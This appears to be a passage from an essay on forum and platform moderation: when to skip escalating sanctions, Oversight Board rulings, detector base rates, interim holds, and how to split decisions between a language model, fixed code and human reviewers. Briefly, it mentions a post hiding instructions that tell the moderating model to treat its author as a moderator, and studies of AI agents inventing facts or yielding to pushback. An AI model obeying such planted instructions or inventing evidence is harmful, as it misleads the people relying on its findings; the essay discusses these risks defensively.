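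A forum could get the same result with one track by making a critical violation worth ten points, but a point total records only what the forum believes a member has done. Before banning someone for a single post, a moderator also has to consider whether the member could do serious damage before the ladder's escalating sanctions stopped him, and how sure anyone is that he broke the rule. A mistaken first finding usually leads to a warning on the ladder, but on the fast track the member loses his account.

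Meta gives posting child sexual exploitation as an example of a violation that can be grave enough by itself to justify skipping steps. It told the Oversight Board that illicit activity involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation can be enough too. Meta also tries to disable accounts that belong to certain people, such as those convicted of sexually abusing children, as soon as it finds the accounts. That rule is about who may join, so warnings don't apply.

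Some violations bring more than an ordinary strike but less than the loss of an account. For its more severe policies, Meta may bar a Facebook user from creating ads or broadcasting live from the first strike. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board found the difference between a "severe" violation and an "egregious" one unclear. The difference affects the penalty, since a severe violation leads to a strike while an egregious one can lead to the loss of the account.

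### Five grounds for an immediate ban

There are five common grounds for skipping steps. Waiting for the next violation is dangerous when the harm is irreversible or imminent. Lesser sanctions probably won't change the owner's behavior if an account exists only for abuse or the owner has already ignored many warnings. Clear intent can support skipping steps for either reason, by showing that waiting is dangerous or that lesser sanctions are unlikely to work.

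Irreversible harm is the strongest ground for skipping steps. Under a ladder, a member can offend again before facing a harsher sanction, which is tolerable when the next offense is another of Ana's insults but not when it might be a stabbing, as with Ben. The harm also has to be grave, because nearly all harm is irreversible to some degree, and even an insult can't be unread. And the ban has to prevent further harm. Banning a member who published a stranger's home address doesn't make anyone forget it, but he may publish it again or target someone else, and that is the reason to ban him. One reason to leave Marek's first violation on the ladder is that his victim could change her phone number, though she shouldn't have to. Moving house is much harder, so a forum could reasonably grade a published address as critical.

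Imminence is a reason to act quickly, but it has little bearing on how long the penalty should last. Ben's threat is for Friday, and a temporary freeze covers that day as well as a permanent ban does. Neither stops him from going to the other member's home, so the forum should also warn that member and, if the threat looks real, call the police. A threat without a date can still be serious, so imminence shouldn't be a requirement for a ban.

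Clear intent separates Ben's threat from a film quotation, but moderators often can't establish it. They can instead look for signs such as a named target, knowledge of where the target lives, repeated attempts to reach her, or a plan. A model given only the post will miss most of these.

Skipping straight to a ban is easier to justify when an account was made only for abuse, because the ban interrupts no legitimate activity. This reasoning fits spam accounts well. It is harder to apply to a new member whose first post is an insult, because although all of his posts have also broken the rules, one post is too little evidence of what an account is for.

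The Romanian profile case, which the Oversight Board announced in December 2026, tests whether a profile alone can justify skipping steps, because the account had no ordinary posts. After two users reported the account, a human reviewer found that its picture of fascist leaders broke the rules. Meta says it would have removed the same picture as a content violation if someone had posted it, but that as a profile picture it also expressed the account's identity and purpose. The account's name contained a slur and a reference to Jewish people, and its description had two lightning-bolt emojis. Together these are better evidence of the account's purpose than the photograph alone, which a student of Romanian history might use carelessly. A ban also takes little from the owner of an empty account, though it achieves little if he opens another.

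The last ground for skipping steps, that warnings have already failed, is the easiest to misuse. The ladder already gives heavier penalties to people with long records, so using the same record to skip the rest of the ladder counts it twice. Even a bad record leaves a lot of doubt about whether someone will break the rules again, as the Roblox figures showed. It also matters which penalties failed. The case for skipping steps is much stronger for someone who has been suspended from posting three times and returned each time to harass the same person than for someone who reoffended after losing a feature he never used.

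### The journalist and the bullseye

In June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on banning an entire account. Meta had disabled the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025. It then asked the Board to review the ban because it found the case hard to reconcile with its commitment to political speech.

The five posts before the Oversight Board dated from December 2024 to July 2025. Two showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. One of those also compared members of the country's political elite to autocrats, while in the other only the threat was intelligible. A third post called her a "whore" and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. Of the two posts that didn't involve her, one used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The other showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.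 It said they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation.

Meta removed those last two soon after they appeared but left the threats up. The journalist eventually complained to Meta employees she knew, and they escalated her complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the post calling her a "whore" and added a strike. It identified the bullseye images and disabled the account only after the second. By then, Meta had restricted the account ten times. The account's strike count was close to the threshold for automatic removal but still below it, so Meta relied on the safety risk to the journalist to justify disabling the account.

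The Board upheld the ban. Its test comes from international human rights law, which allows a restriction on speech only if the rule is clear, the aim is legitimate and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. To be necessary, a restriction must, among other things, be the least intrusive measure that will achieve the aim. The aim here was to protect the journalist's life and safety.

The Board read the images as credible threats to shoot her and as encouragement to others to do so. It has allowed threats in political speech when it judged them figurative, such as an Iranian protest slogan, but it found no sign that these images were figurative. The comparison with autocrats was political opinion, but the bullseye was unrelated to it. The Board thought his large following increased the danger more than it showed a public interest in hearing from him. It treated his record of strikes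 as evidence that he didn't respond to warnings or heavier sanctions, which was relevant but not decisive. The Board therefore concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep her safe.

That conclusion is plausible, but the Board doesn't fully argue for it. Just removing the two images would have been less intrusive, but there is a strong case against stopping there because he had kept targeting her. A one-year suspension would also have been less intrusive. The Board mentions no mitigating factors that would favor a suspension, but it doesn't explain how a permanent ban would protect her better than a year's suspension with a review at the end.

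His record is also weaker evidence than it looks. All ten restrictions were limits on live broadcasting, and the Board itself doubts their effect. His record therefore shows that he ignored repeated warnings, but not how he would have reacted to losing the ability to post.

The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence, had stalked her offline and had prompted many threats from his followers. Meta might not have known this when the images appeared, but the Board thought it could have inquired once she complained. That is good advice for any moderator handling a threat, because the target may already know whether the sender is a stranger making a crude joke or a man who has waited outside her office. The ban reduced the man's audience, but he went on posting on other platforms, where far fewer people follow him.

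The Board mostly criticized issues surrounding the ban, not the ban itself. Meta had exposed the journalist to what the Board called an "intolerable risk" by reviewing the threats so late, and a target without friends at the company would have had no one to ask for help. Meta's criteria for a single-violation ban were too open. It said it considered factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which could cover almost anything. The Board also objected to the lack of penalties between the ordinary ladder and a permanent ban.

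SMEX, a digital-rights group that had submitted a comment on the case, agreed with the ban and with the criticism. It wants Meta to put everything about disabling accounts in one policy and to state in each rule when a violation can lead to a disabled account. Meta welcomed the decision and promised initial responses after reviewing the Board's recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Because the case was a pilot, however, the Board issued only principles for the whole industry, not formal recommendations. Meta has to respond to formal recommendations, so the pilot probably gave the Board less leverage than an ordinary case.

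### Trump's indefinite suspension

The Board had faced a different kind of step-skipping five years earlier. On January 6, 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, President Donald Trump posted a video in which he told the rioters to go home but also said, "We love you. You're very special." A written statement later that day called his supporters "great patriots". Facebook removed both posts and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day, after reviewing his other recent statements and the severity of the violence, it extended the block indefinitely, with a minimum of two weeks.

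Facebook had found five earlier violations on Donald Trump's page without restricting his account for any of them. It then moved from no account-level penalty to an open-ended suspension in about a day. Facebook (2021) explained that its first priority was to assist the peaceful transfer of power. The suspension continued after the transfer on January 20, and the company asked the Oversight Board to rule on it.

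In *Former President Trump's suspension*, the Oversight Board agreed that Facebook was right to restrict Trump's accounts on January 6 and 7. It used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on incitement: the context, the speaker's status, his intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how imminent the harm was. The Board couldn't reach a firm conclusion about Trump's intent, so it relied on the view that he knew or should have known that his words risked legitimizing violence. A platform can therefore treat a violation as severe without proving what its author intended.

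The Board rejected the indefinite suspension because Facebook's rules didn't mention such a penalty and nobody could tell what would end it. It gave the company six months to choose a defined penalty based on how serious the violation was and how likely future harm was. It also recommended that, before an influential user's time-limited suspension ends, Facebook check whether the danger has passed and, if it hasn't, impose another fixed term.

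Speaking for Facebook, Clegg (2021) called the original decision "necessary and right" in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*. Facebook later set the suspension at two years. Its newer rules for public figures also include a milder option, described in Meta's *restricting accounts by public figures*, that leaves a post visible on the person's own page but keeps it out of followers' feeds.

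The Board rejected an indefinite suspension but later upheld a permanent ban, which is harsher. Unlike the indefinite suspension, the permanent ban was provided for in Meta's published rules, which said, however imperfectly, what could lead to it. An indefinite suspension leaves the user waiting for a decision that nobody has promised to make. The same problem can arise on a small forum when a moderator freezes an account "while we look into it" and then forgets.

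### How a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Neither case involved much doubt about who had posted what. In many of the more than 750 public comments on the bullseye case, however, people said Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation posts they had never made. The comments don't prove these claims, but *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) also reports mistaken deletions.

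A severity grade doesn't measure how likely the finding is to be correct, and for very rare violations the likelihood can be surprisingly low.

Suppose one upload in 100,000 is truly criminal. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only one innocent upload in 10,000. Out of ten million uploads:

| | Uploads | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | about 1,000 |

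Only 95 of about 1,095 flags (8.7%) are correct. If each upload came from a different person, banning everyone flagged would ban more than ten innocent people for each guilty one. The detector is still very good and clears 99.99% of innocent uploads, but there are so many innocent uploads that the 0.01% it wrongly flags outnumber the guilty ones.

Catching every criminal upload would barely help, because still only 100 of 1,100 flags (9.1%) would be correct. Reducing false flags helps far more. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 400,000 innocent uploads, there would be 25 false flags, and 79% of all flags would be correct.

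The reliability of a flag also depends on which uploads are checked. If the same detector checks only uploads that users have reported, and one in 100 of those is criminal, about 99% of its flags will be correct. That assumes it makes no more mistakes on reported uploads than on others, which is optimistic because people tend to report things that look bad. Even so, a platform shouldn't apply the same confidence threshold to reported uploads as to others.

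An enforcement system should not treat a language model's stated confidence as the probability of guilt, since some models state very high confidence when they are wrong. The share of similar past flags that careful reviewers confirmed is a better starting point.

### Ban, ladder or hold

If there is an 8.7% chance that a user is a child abuser, banning them looks reckless, but so does only giving them more warnings. An interim hold is a reversible freeze on the account until a person has reviewed the case. Whether it is the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

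Suppose the forum assigns these costs:

| Action | Cost if the member is innocent | Cost if the member is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on the ladder | 0 | 100 |
| Interim hold | 1 | 5 |
| Permanent ban | 20 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. A wrongful ban is as bad as 20 wrongful holds, and leaving a dangerous account active is five times as bad as a wrongful ban. The 5 for holding a guilty member covers both the work of review and any damage the member can still do. The zero for an innocent member on the ladder assumes that a flag alone adds no strike.

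If p is the probability that the member is guilty, the expected losses are 100p for the ladder, (1 − p) + 5p = 1 + 4p for the hold, and 20(1 − p) for the ban. The hold has a lower expected loss than the ladder when 1 + 4p < 100p, or p > 1/96 (about 1%), and a lower expected loss than the ban when 1 + 4p < 20 − 20p, or p < 19/24 (about 79%). The hold is therefore the best choice when p is between about 1% and 79%.

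When the probability p that a flagged account is guilty is 8.7%, the expected loss per flag is 8.7 for the ladder, 18.3 for a ban and 1.3 for a hold. Across all 1,095 flags, the totals are 9,500, 20,000 and 1,475. A forum that can't hold accounts should ban only when p is above 16.7%. At 8.7%, it should use the ladder, which leaves all 95 guilty accounts active, because banning 1,000 innocent people would cause a greater loss.

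The same calculation works for Ben. If reviewers have confirmed 60% of similar threats as real, the expected loss is 60 for the ladder, 8 for the ban and 3.4 for the hold. The forum should freeze his account immediately and find out about the film before it bans him.

If the probability that a member is guilty is 8.7%, the forum would need further evidence about 40 times as common among guilty members as among innocent ones to justify an immediate ban. A message offering to sell more of the same material might be enough. Running the same model on the same upload again almost certainly wouldn't be, because the model would tend to repeat any mistake it made the first time.

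#### When the costs change

| Change to the example | The hold is cheapest when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 1% and 79% |
| A wrongful ban costs 100, not 20 | 1% and 95% |
| A guilty account left on the ladder costs 1,000, not 100 | 0.1% and 79% |
| Holding an innocent member costs 10, not 1 | 9.5% and 67% |
| Holding a guilty member costs 50, not 5 | 2% and 28% |
| Both kinds of hold cost more, at 10 and 50 | Never |

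McConnell points out that a ban can take away a small business owner's livelihood or someone's entire photo library. A false accusation of child abuse is also far worse than a false accusation of spamming. When the alleged violation is graver, banning an innocent person and failing to stop a real violator both usually do more harm, so the forum should be quicker to freeze the account and slower to make the ban final.

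The second change fits violations that could kill someone. It lowers the threshold for a hold to a 0.1% chance that the accusation is true, but leaves the threshold for a ban at 79%. When the alleged violation is more dangerous, weaker evidence is enough to justify acting, as long as the action is reversible.

### What makes a hold fail

The hold is most likely to fail because review is slow. If each day of a hold does 1 unit of harm to an innocent member, and a flag has an 8.7% chance of being correct, the hold is better than the ladder for only about nine days. By day ten its expected harm is 9.6, compared with 8.7 for the ladder. Reviewing the 1,095 flags at ten minutes each takes about 180 hours, and a forum without the staff for that can't really offer the hold.

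Even a one-day freeze is too long for some accounts. The Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for taking so long to correct a mistake against the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, before the midterm elections. A freeze that lasts through the day of a protest harms the organizers almost as much as a ban. The Board also asked why the account wasn't in Meta's cross-check program, which can ensure that a person reviews a decision against an important civic group before it takes effect. Promptly reviewing each ban for a single violation before imposing it would give ordinary users much of the same protection.

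A hold can also leave the dangerous part of the account working. If Ben can't post but can still send private messages, he can go on threatening the other member. The fifth row of the table shows that a leaky hold is worse than a ban once p reaches 28%. The hold has to cover whatever the member could use to do the harm, and any other accounts that clearly belong to him. A hold that is both slow and leaky is not the best of the three options at any value of p.

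These costs also assume that the reviewer is always right. Suppose reviewers ban 10% of innocent members and release 5% of guilty ones. The cost of a hold rises to 3 for an innocent member (1 + 0.1 × 20) and 10 for a guilty one (5 + 0.05 × 100), and the range shrinks to between 3% and 63%. If reviewers approve every flag, a hold only delays the ban.

A hold needs a deadline, such as 24 hours, and a named person responsible for meeting it. If the deadline passes, the case should go to someone senior who either releases the account or extends the hold once, for a fixed time and with a written reason. This follows the Board's 2021 ruling on open-ended penalties. The forum should hide the post and preserve a copy as evidence, but add no points until the review is over. If the review ends in a suspension, the days spent on hold should count toward it.

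### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer deciding whether to skip the ladder could answer these questions in writing:

1. Which words, image or action broke which rule?
2. How often have reviewers confirmed flags like this one?
3. What is the most plausible innocent explanation, such as a quotation, a news report, a joke between friends or a hijacked account, and who could confirm it?
4. What could the member do next if the account stayed active, and could anyone repair the damage?
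5. Is there a target, a date, a place, a weapon or an audience that makes the harm more likely or closer?
6. Does the account have any legitimate use, and how many posts is that answer based on?
7. Which warnings did the member open, and did earlier penalties take away anything he used?
8. Would a fixed suspension or the loss of one feature prevent the same harm?

If the third question is still open, the account should stay on hold until someone has checked. If the answer to the eighth question is yes, the reviewer should choose the lighter penalty.

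In Ben's case, the moderator freezes the account and writes to the member he threatened. If she replies that they watched the film together last night, the moderator restores Ben's account and apologizes to him. If she says she has never met him and he has just sent her a photo of her front door, the moderator bans him and helps her contact the police.

People disagree about how tightly such a list should bind the reviewer. Meta told the Board that judging case by case lets it "remain flexible and respond swiftly to high-risk accounts". SMEX shares the Board's concern that undefined factors can lead reviewers to different decisions, and wants a framework that draws on the Board's earlier rulings and on European law. The Board is somewhere between them. It worries that too much discretion will lead to different outcomes on the same facts, but also that too many instructions will lead to a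 "robotic analysis" that misses real threats. For example, a list of forbidden phrases would not have covered a bullseye drawn over a face.

The Board suggests that the lack of specific guidance may explain why Meta failed to act on the threats. It is also possible that nobody looked at the images properly until the journalist found someone to contact, in which case better criteria for banning people would not have helped.

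The comparison of harms suggests giving reviewers more freedom with light sanctions than with severe ones. A mistaken one-day hold does little damage, so a moderator should be able to impose one on a well-founded suspicion, even if no rule anticipated the threat. A permanent ban should require a published ground and written answers to all eight questions. Reviewers could still choose a lighter sanction than the rules allow, but they should have to give a reason for that too, or popular members will get most of the leniency. The drawback is that someone who does something terrible and entirely new might get a long suspension instead of a ban, at least until the forum updates its rules.

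## Dividing the decision between the model, fixed rules and people

A reviewer can answer eight written questions before a permanent ban, but nobody has time to do that for every insult. Software has to handle most cases on the invented forum, and the forum has to decide which parts of the work to give a language model. The quickest design is to show the model the post and the member's record and ask for a penalty. The model would often give a sensible answer, but when it didn't, nobody could tell whether it had misread the post, overrated the harm or miscounted the strikes.

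It is safer to split the work into six steps, each with an output that someone can check. In March, for example, Ana violated the rules by following another member, Victor, from thread to thread to mock him. Her latest reply to him is "Still at it, genius?"

| Step | Who does it | Result for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Did she break a rule? | Model | Yes, the rule against harassment |
| How serious was it? | Model, using written anchor cases | Moderate, 2 points |
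| What is on her record? | Code | 1 unexpired point |
| What is the penalty? | Code | 3 points, so a 24-hour suspension |
| Is there a reason to depart from it? | Model, choosing from a closed list | None |
| Does a person need to confirm it? | Code checks, and a person confirms if so | No |

### What each step could do instead

The model receives the post, the thread around it, the forum's rules and a few similar past decisions, and returns "violation", "no violation" or "not enough information". If it returns "not enough information", code fetches more context, such as Ana's earlier replies to Victor, and runs the model again. This adds a second call and a short delay, but without the third option the model's output would be a guess when context is missing. The forum could instead train a classifier on its past removals, which would be cheaper to run but harder to update when the rules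 change.

For the severity grade, the model compares the post with anchor cases, which are short written examples whose grade the forum has already settled. Ana's first insult could be an anchor for low, and Marek's post with a member's phone number an anchor for high. Without anchors, the forum would not have defined what a 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 means, and the model's grading could change with its next version. Some newer models accept anchors directly. The ones that Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* can place a text on a scale with two to ten written anchors, though the researchers tried this only for toxicity scores. The forum could instead fix one grade per rule and let code assign it. That would be consistent, but two sarcastic replies would get the same grade as two months of harassment.

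Code should read the member's record, because this only involves checking dates and adding points. The alternative is to have an AI agent browse the member's profile. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks in which the visible post points to the wrong action and the deciding evidence is on another page, such as the user's history. On the tasks set in a copy of Reddit, the models opened an average of 43% to 62% of the pages they needed. The model that made the best decisions on those tasks scored 76.7% for its decisions but only 30.3% for its reasoning, so it often reached the right answer without the right evidence. Across all the tasks, which also covered shopping and Wikipedia, 12.6% of runs contained made-up facts. Later models may do better, but a forum has no reason to risk an invented strike when a few lines of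 code can do the counting.

Code also looks up the penalty in a fixed table. If the model chose the penalty, two members with the same grade and the same points could get different suspensions. The table also limits what someone can achieve by hiding instructions in a post, such as telling the model to treat the author as a moderator. If the model can output only a finding and a grade, the instructions might get the post approved, but they can't shorten a suspension already running.

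A fixed table can't account for circumstances it doesn't mention, so the model may propose a departure from it, giving a reason from a closed list. It might propose a lighter penalty because the other member provoked the author, or because the author apologized before anyone complained. It might propose a heavier one because the post recruits others to join in or mentions contact outside the forum. Code rejects any proposal that lacks a listed reason or a supporting quotation, and limits the change to one rung. A lighter penalty takes effect immediately, while a heavier one waits for a person to review it.

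If the model could write its own reasons, it could justify nearly anything, and the forum couldn't count how often each reason came up. The closed list will miss some good reasons, but an "other" option can send those cases to a person.

A person confirms anything the forum can't properly undo, such as a permanent ban or a report to the police, and reads the member's strikes before any suspension longer than a day. Having people confirm everything would be safer, but reviewing 1,000 flags a day at two minutes each would take 33 hours. The reviewer should write down a finding before seeing the model's, since people easily agree with an answer already on the screen. Questioning the model is a poor substitute for a second opinion. In *LLM-Mod* (2024), an early test of GPT-3.5 on Reddit rules, the model flagged a pun about working "8 hours gay" as offensive, then changed its answer when the researchers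 told it the joke didn't discriminate.

### Whether the model should see the user's history

Ana's "Still at it, genius?" is hardly a violation by itself, but it is harassment when it follows eleven similar replies to Victor in two weeks. A model that sees one post at a time can't apply a rule against harassment or spam.

Showing the model a member's strikes is different, because each strike is an earlier conclusion that may be wrong. In the earlier example, a member with 2,000 harmless posts a year had a 32% chance of three or more false strikes. If the first strike makes the model three times as likely to wrongly flag her later posts, that chance rises to 71%. Her chance of reaching ten, enough for a ban, rises from 0.005% to about 4%. The tripling is an assumption, but even a smaller effect would concentrate errors on members who have already received a false strike.

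Persistent offenders on the forum break rules five times as often as ordinary members, so a borderline post by someone with a record is more likely to be a real violation. If the only goal were to judge each post as accurately as possible, it would make sense to show the model past strikes. But the forum uses the record again when it adds up the points, so the same strikes would count twice. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule also treated each month's violation as separate evidence. If the second finding depends partly on the first, two strikes are weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

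A reasonable compromise is to show the model what people did but hide what moderators concluded, including all strikes, penalties and notes. For insults, the model gets the post and its thread. For harassment, code adds every message between the two members in the past 30 days. Victor's messages are included because he may have started the quarrel, or the two may be old friends who talk like this. For spam, code adds the author's other recent posts. The extra context makes each check longer and more expensive, and the harassment check will still miss someone who harasses a different person each day.

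The poster's identity raises a similar problem. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), models chose which of two posts more urgently needed manual review. One model's reasoning mentioned that a user was Black and that context mattered "immensely". Considering identity can be the right way to read a reclaimed slur, whose meaning depends on who is speaking, but it also means that a profile picture could decide who gets a strike. The forum can hide names and pictures by default, and send a case to a person who knows the community when the decision depends on whether the poster belongs to it.

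### How well models apply written rules

The six steps rely on an approach that Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify (2025) call *Policy-as-Prompt*. The platform puts its written rules into the model's instructions instead of training the model on labeled examples.

Early results were poor. In *LLM-Mod*, GPT-3.5 left alone 92.3% of 600 acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of 144 violations, some of which the researchers had written themselves. It recognized a forbidden hypothetical question that contained the words "what if", but missed a violation in a debating community where the poster didn't hold the view he was presenting. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) had six open models check over 50,000 Mastodon posts against each server's own rules. Expert reviewers found the output reliable and useful, and the researchers recommended such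 models for use alongside human moderators.

Newer models find more violations. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave several models Bluesky's rules. These are the results for a random sample of posts:

| System | Flags that were correct | Violations found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0.60 |
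| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% | 12% | 0.22 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score: 2 × 0.55 × 0.67 / (0.55 + 0.67) = 0.60. By that measure the models easily beat Bluesky's system. But F1 weights false flags and missed violations equally, and false flags matter more to a forum that issues strikes. If every flag brought a strike, 45% of Gemini's strikes would go to people who had broken no rule. These models look ready to choose posts for a reviewer, but not to punish people found in a random sweep. They did better on posts that resembled ones Bluesky had already moderated, where 72% to 80% of their flags were correct. The random sample of 1,000 posts contained fewer than 30 violations, so the ranking of the models could easily change with another sample.

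When Majumdar and colleagues added each rule's scope and exceptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. The exceptions also explain some disagreements between models. Gemma 4 labeled some posts rude, citing the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 labeled the same posts safe, citing an exception.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) divides moderation into four tasks: finding the rules that apply, working out how they interact, judging whether there is enough information, and deciding the case once the missing context arrives. The ten models tested did worst at working out how rules interact, where the best scored 64.8 out of 100. A model can therefore give the right verdict without understanding why an exception applies, so the forum should make it name both the rule and any exception it considered.

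#### Adding past decisions

Human moderators learn a rule partly from earlier cases, and models can too. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models written rules, then added the five most similar past decisions while keeping the rules and possible answers the same. The models return a choice and a confidence score instead of free text. An answer counted as correct only if the model named the right rule or correctly found no violation. For the stronger model, Jev, the results were:

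| Test | Rules only | Rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Reddit communities in the full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Facebook's hate-speech rules | 29.4% | 51.6% |

Past decisions clearly helped Jev, but a program that always answered "no violation" would score 50%, because half of the Reddit comments broke no rule. GPT-5.2's best published score on the full Reddit test was 57.7%. The weaker model, Laya, gained 1.4 percentage points on that test and lost 1.4 in the six large communities.

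Jev's confidence scores could help the forum decide which cases to send to a person. On Bluesky posts, Jev was at least 0.8 confident in 72% of its decisions, and 94% of those were correct. On the full Reddit test with rules and past decisions, it was that confident in 41% of cases, and only 68% of those decisions were correct. Out of 1,000 cases, the forum would automate about 720 with 41 errors at the Bluesky rates, and 410 with 133 errors at the Reddit rates. A threshold that works for obviously harmful content can fail badly on a community's own rules, so the forum has to set the threshold using its own cases.

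Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions can also pass on past mistakes. If moderators used to punish reclaimed slurs, a model shown the five nearest cases will keep punishing them. The forum should use only decisions that a person has confirmed, and delete any that a reviewer later overturns. Similar cases can also help a model put an unwritten standard into words. In *CHAIRO*, Lu, Mou and Wu (2026) trained a model to draw a rule from comparable cases before deciding. Its overall F1 was 89.2, compared with 84.7 when the rules came from single posts. The members should still approve any such rule before the forum punishes people under it.

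### What instructions can't guarantee

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to relying on this approach. Their technical argument is that an instruction influences a model without binding it. The forum's rules also rank below the instructions of the company that built the model. The forum doesn't control those instructions and may not be able to see them. A test by Palla and colleagues supports the worry about reliability. GPT-4o-mini was about 79% accurate with each of two versions of the same policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter wording, but it reached different verdicts on some items.

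The six steps answer part of this objection. Whatever the model outputs, code applies the published table, and no member loses an account without a person's approval. The finding that a member broke a rule has no such guarantee, so the forum has to measure how often it is wrong. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the instructions and the reason for it, and keeping a library of difficult cases. The forum can rerun those cases after each change.

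The second argument is that volunteers learn what their rules mean by applying them and arguing over hard cases. Neumann and colleagues expect that a community that hands this work to a model will lose that knowledge, and may start rewriting its rules so that the model can follow them. They offer no measurements, but the concern is plausible, and better models wouldn't remove it. The forum could have volunteers decide a random sample of cases every week without the model's help, which would keep them in practice and supply new precedents.

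They conclude that models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. Applied strictly, this would require a person to approve every warning. The forum instead lets the model's finding stand for warnings and one-day suspensions, where an error does limited harm, and makes named people responsible for the rules, the table and the error rate. This arrangement is defensible only if a member can have a person review the case afterwards.

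### Choosing the action that should work best

So far, the penalty has depended on what the member did and on their record. Engineers at Meta built a system that instead predicts what each available action would achieve. In *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025), Wilson, Goh and colleagues argue that after detecting abuse, a platform still has to choose a response that stops it without driving away innocent users.

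The system tackled scraping, in which programs collect users' data in bulk. For each suspicious account, it predicted how much scraping would follow each action and how many days of normal use the platform would lose. It then chose the action with the lowest weighted total, mostly relying on what had worked before but sometimes trying other actions to learn more. The possible actions included a warning, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for programs) and disabling the account temporarily. Here is an invented example:

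| Action | Predicted scraping requests | Active days lost | Total if a lost day counts as 500 requests | Total if it counts as 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| CAPTCHA | 4,000 | 1 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Disable account | 0 | 6 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

The system disables the account with the lower weight and shows a CAPTCHA with the higher one. The user did the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes only from the company's priorities.

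Meta compared the system with its existing hand-written rules in randomized experiments with about 546,000 accounts per group on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. Scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no significant harm to measures of normal use. The Instagram result was measured against a weak baseline, a rule that either disabled an account or did nothing. Facebook's old rules were more sophisticated, which left less room for improvement.

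The system adapted quickly. When a bug trapped people in an identity check, the system stopped choosing that check within two days. When scrapers learned to get past a new warning, the system cut its use of the warning from 13% of cases to 4%. Meta also added the price of text messages to the costs the system weighs, which cut spending on verification texts by 80% without a significant change in scraping. Considering that expense is sensible when choosing a security check, but it would be hard to defend when deciding whom to suspend for an insult.

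The study doesn't show that the method would work for insults or threats. Its predictions leave out how an action affects other users, including the target, who matters most in harassment. Counting lost active days could also favor heavy users, because someone who visits every day has more days to lose. And the system learns partly by trying actions on real people. Wilson and colleagues limited the experiment to accounts flagged by classifiers that were over 90% accurate, so up to one in ten of the flagged users could have been innocent.

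### A simulated moderator that weighs proportionality

*Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* applies a similar idea to harmful posts and includes proportionality in the calculation. Tessa and four co-authors simulated a platform with 10,000 users over 100 steps and repeated each experiment ten times. Every post had a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and the moderator could choose among five actions. Each action counted as proportionate within a range of scores.

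| Action | Proportionate range | Effect on the post's reach and harm | Effect on the user's later behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–0.2 | None | None |
| Warning | 0.2–0.4 | None | 10% less harmful |
| Demotion | 0.4–0.6 | Down 75% | None |
| Removal | 0.6–0.8 | Down 100% | 20% less harmful, 20% less active |
| Ban | 0.8–1.0 | Down 100% | Never posts again |

An action a outside its range receives a penalty P, which grows with the square of the distance:

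P(a, v) = 0 if min ≤ v ≤ max

P(a, v) = (min − v)² if v < min, so the action is too harsh

P(a, v) = (v − max)² if v > max, so the action is too mild

Banning someone for a post that scores 0.5 gives (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, while a ban for a post that scores 0.7 gives only 0.01, so the formula penalizes slightly excessive sanctions very little.

The moderator adds the average of these penalties to three other losses, for missing the platform's targets for harmfulness, activity and engagement. Each of these three losses is the square of the relative gap from the target, so activity 20% below target adds 0.2² = 0.04. The harmfulness target was an average of 0.3 per post, and the activity and engagement targets were the levels the platform would have without moderation.

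The study compares two adaptive moderators with simpler rules. Model predictive control (MPC) estimates the effects of every possible action up to 50 steps ahead and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss. The other, a PID controller, works more like a thermostat. It decides how much correction the platform needs from the current gap, the accumulated gap and the latest change, then picks actions that add up to roughly that amount. On a stable platform, the losses were:

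| Moderator | Harmfulness | Activity | Engagement | Proportionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.462 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.621 |
| Always the proportionate action | 0 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0 | 0.315 |
| MPC | 0 | 0.038 | 0.042 | Almost 0 | 0.080 |
| PID | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

MPC never banned anyone on the stable platform, and PID did so only briefly at the start. The purely proportionate rule met the harmfulness target and scored worse only because its bans and removals reduced activity and engagement. The difference between 0.315 and 0.065 therefore comes from the adaptive moderators keeping more people posting, not from better protection against harm.

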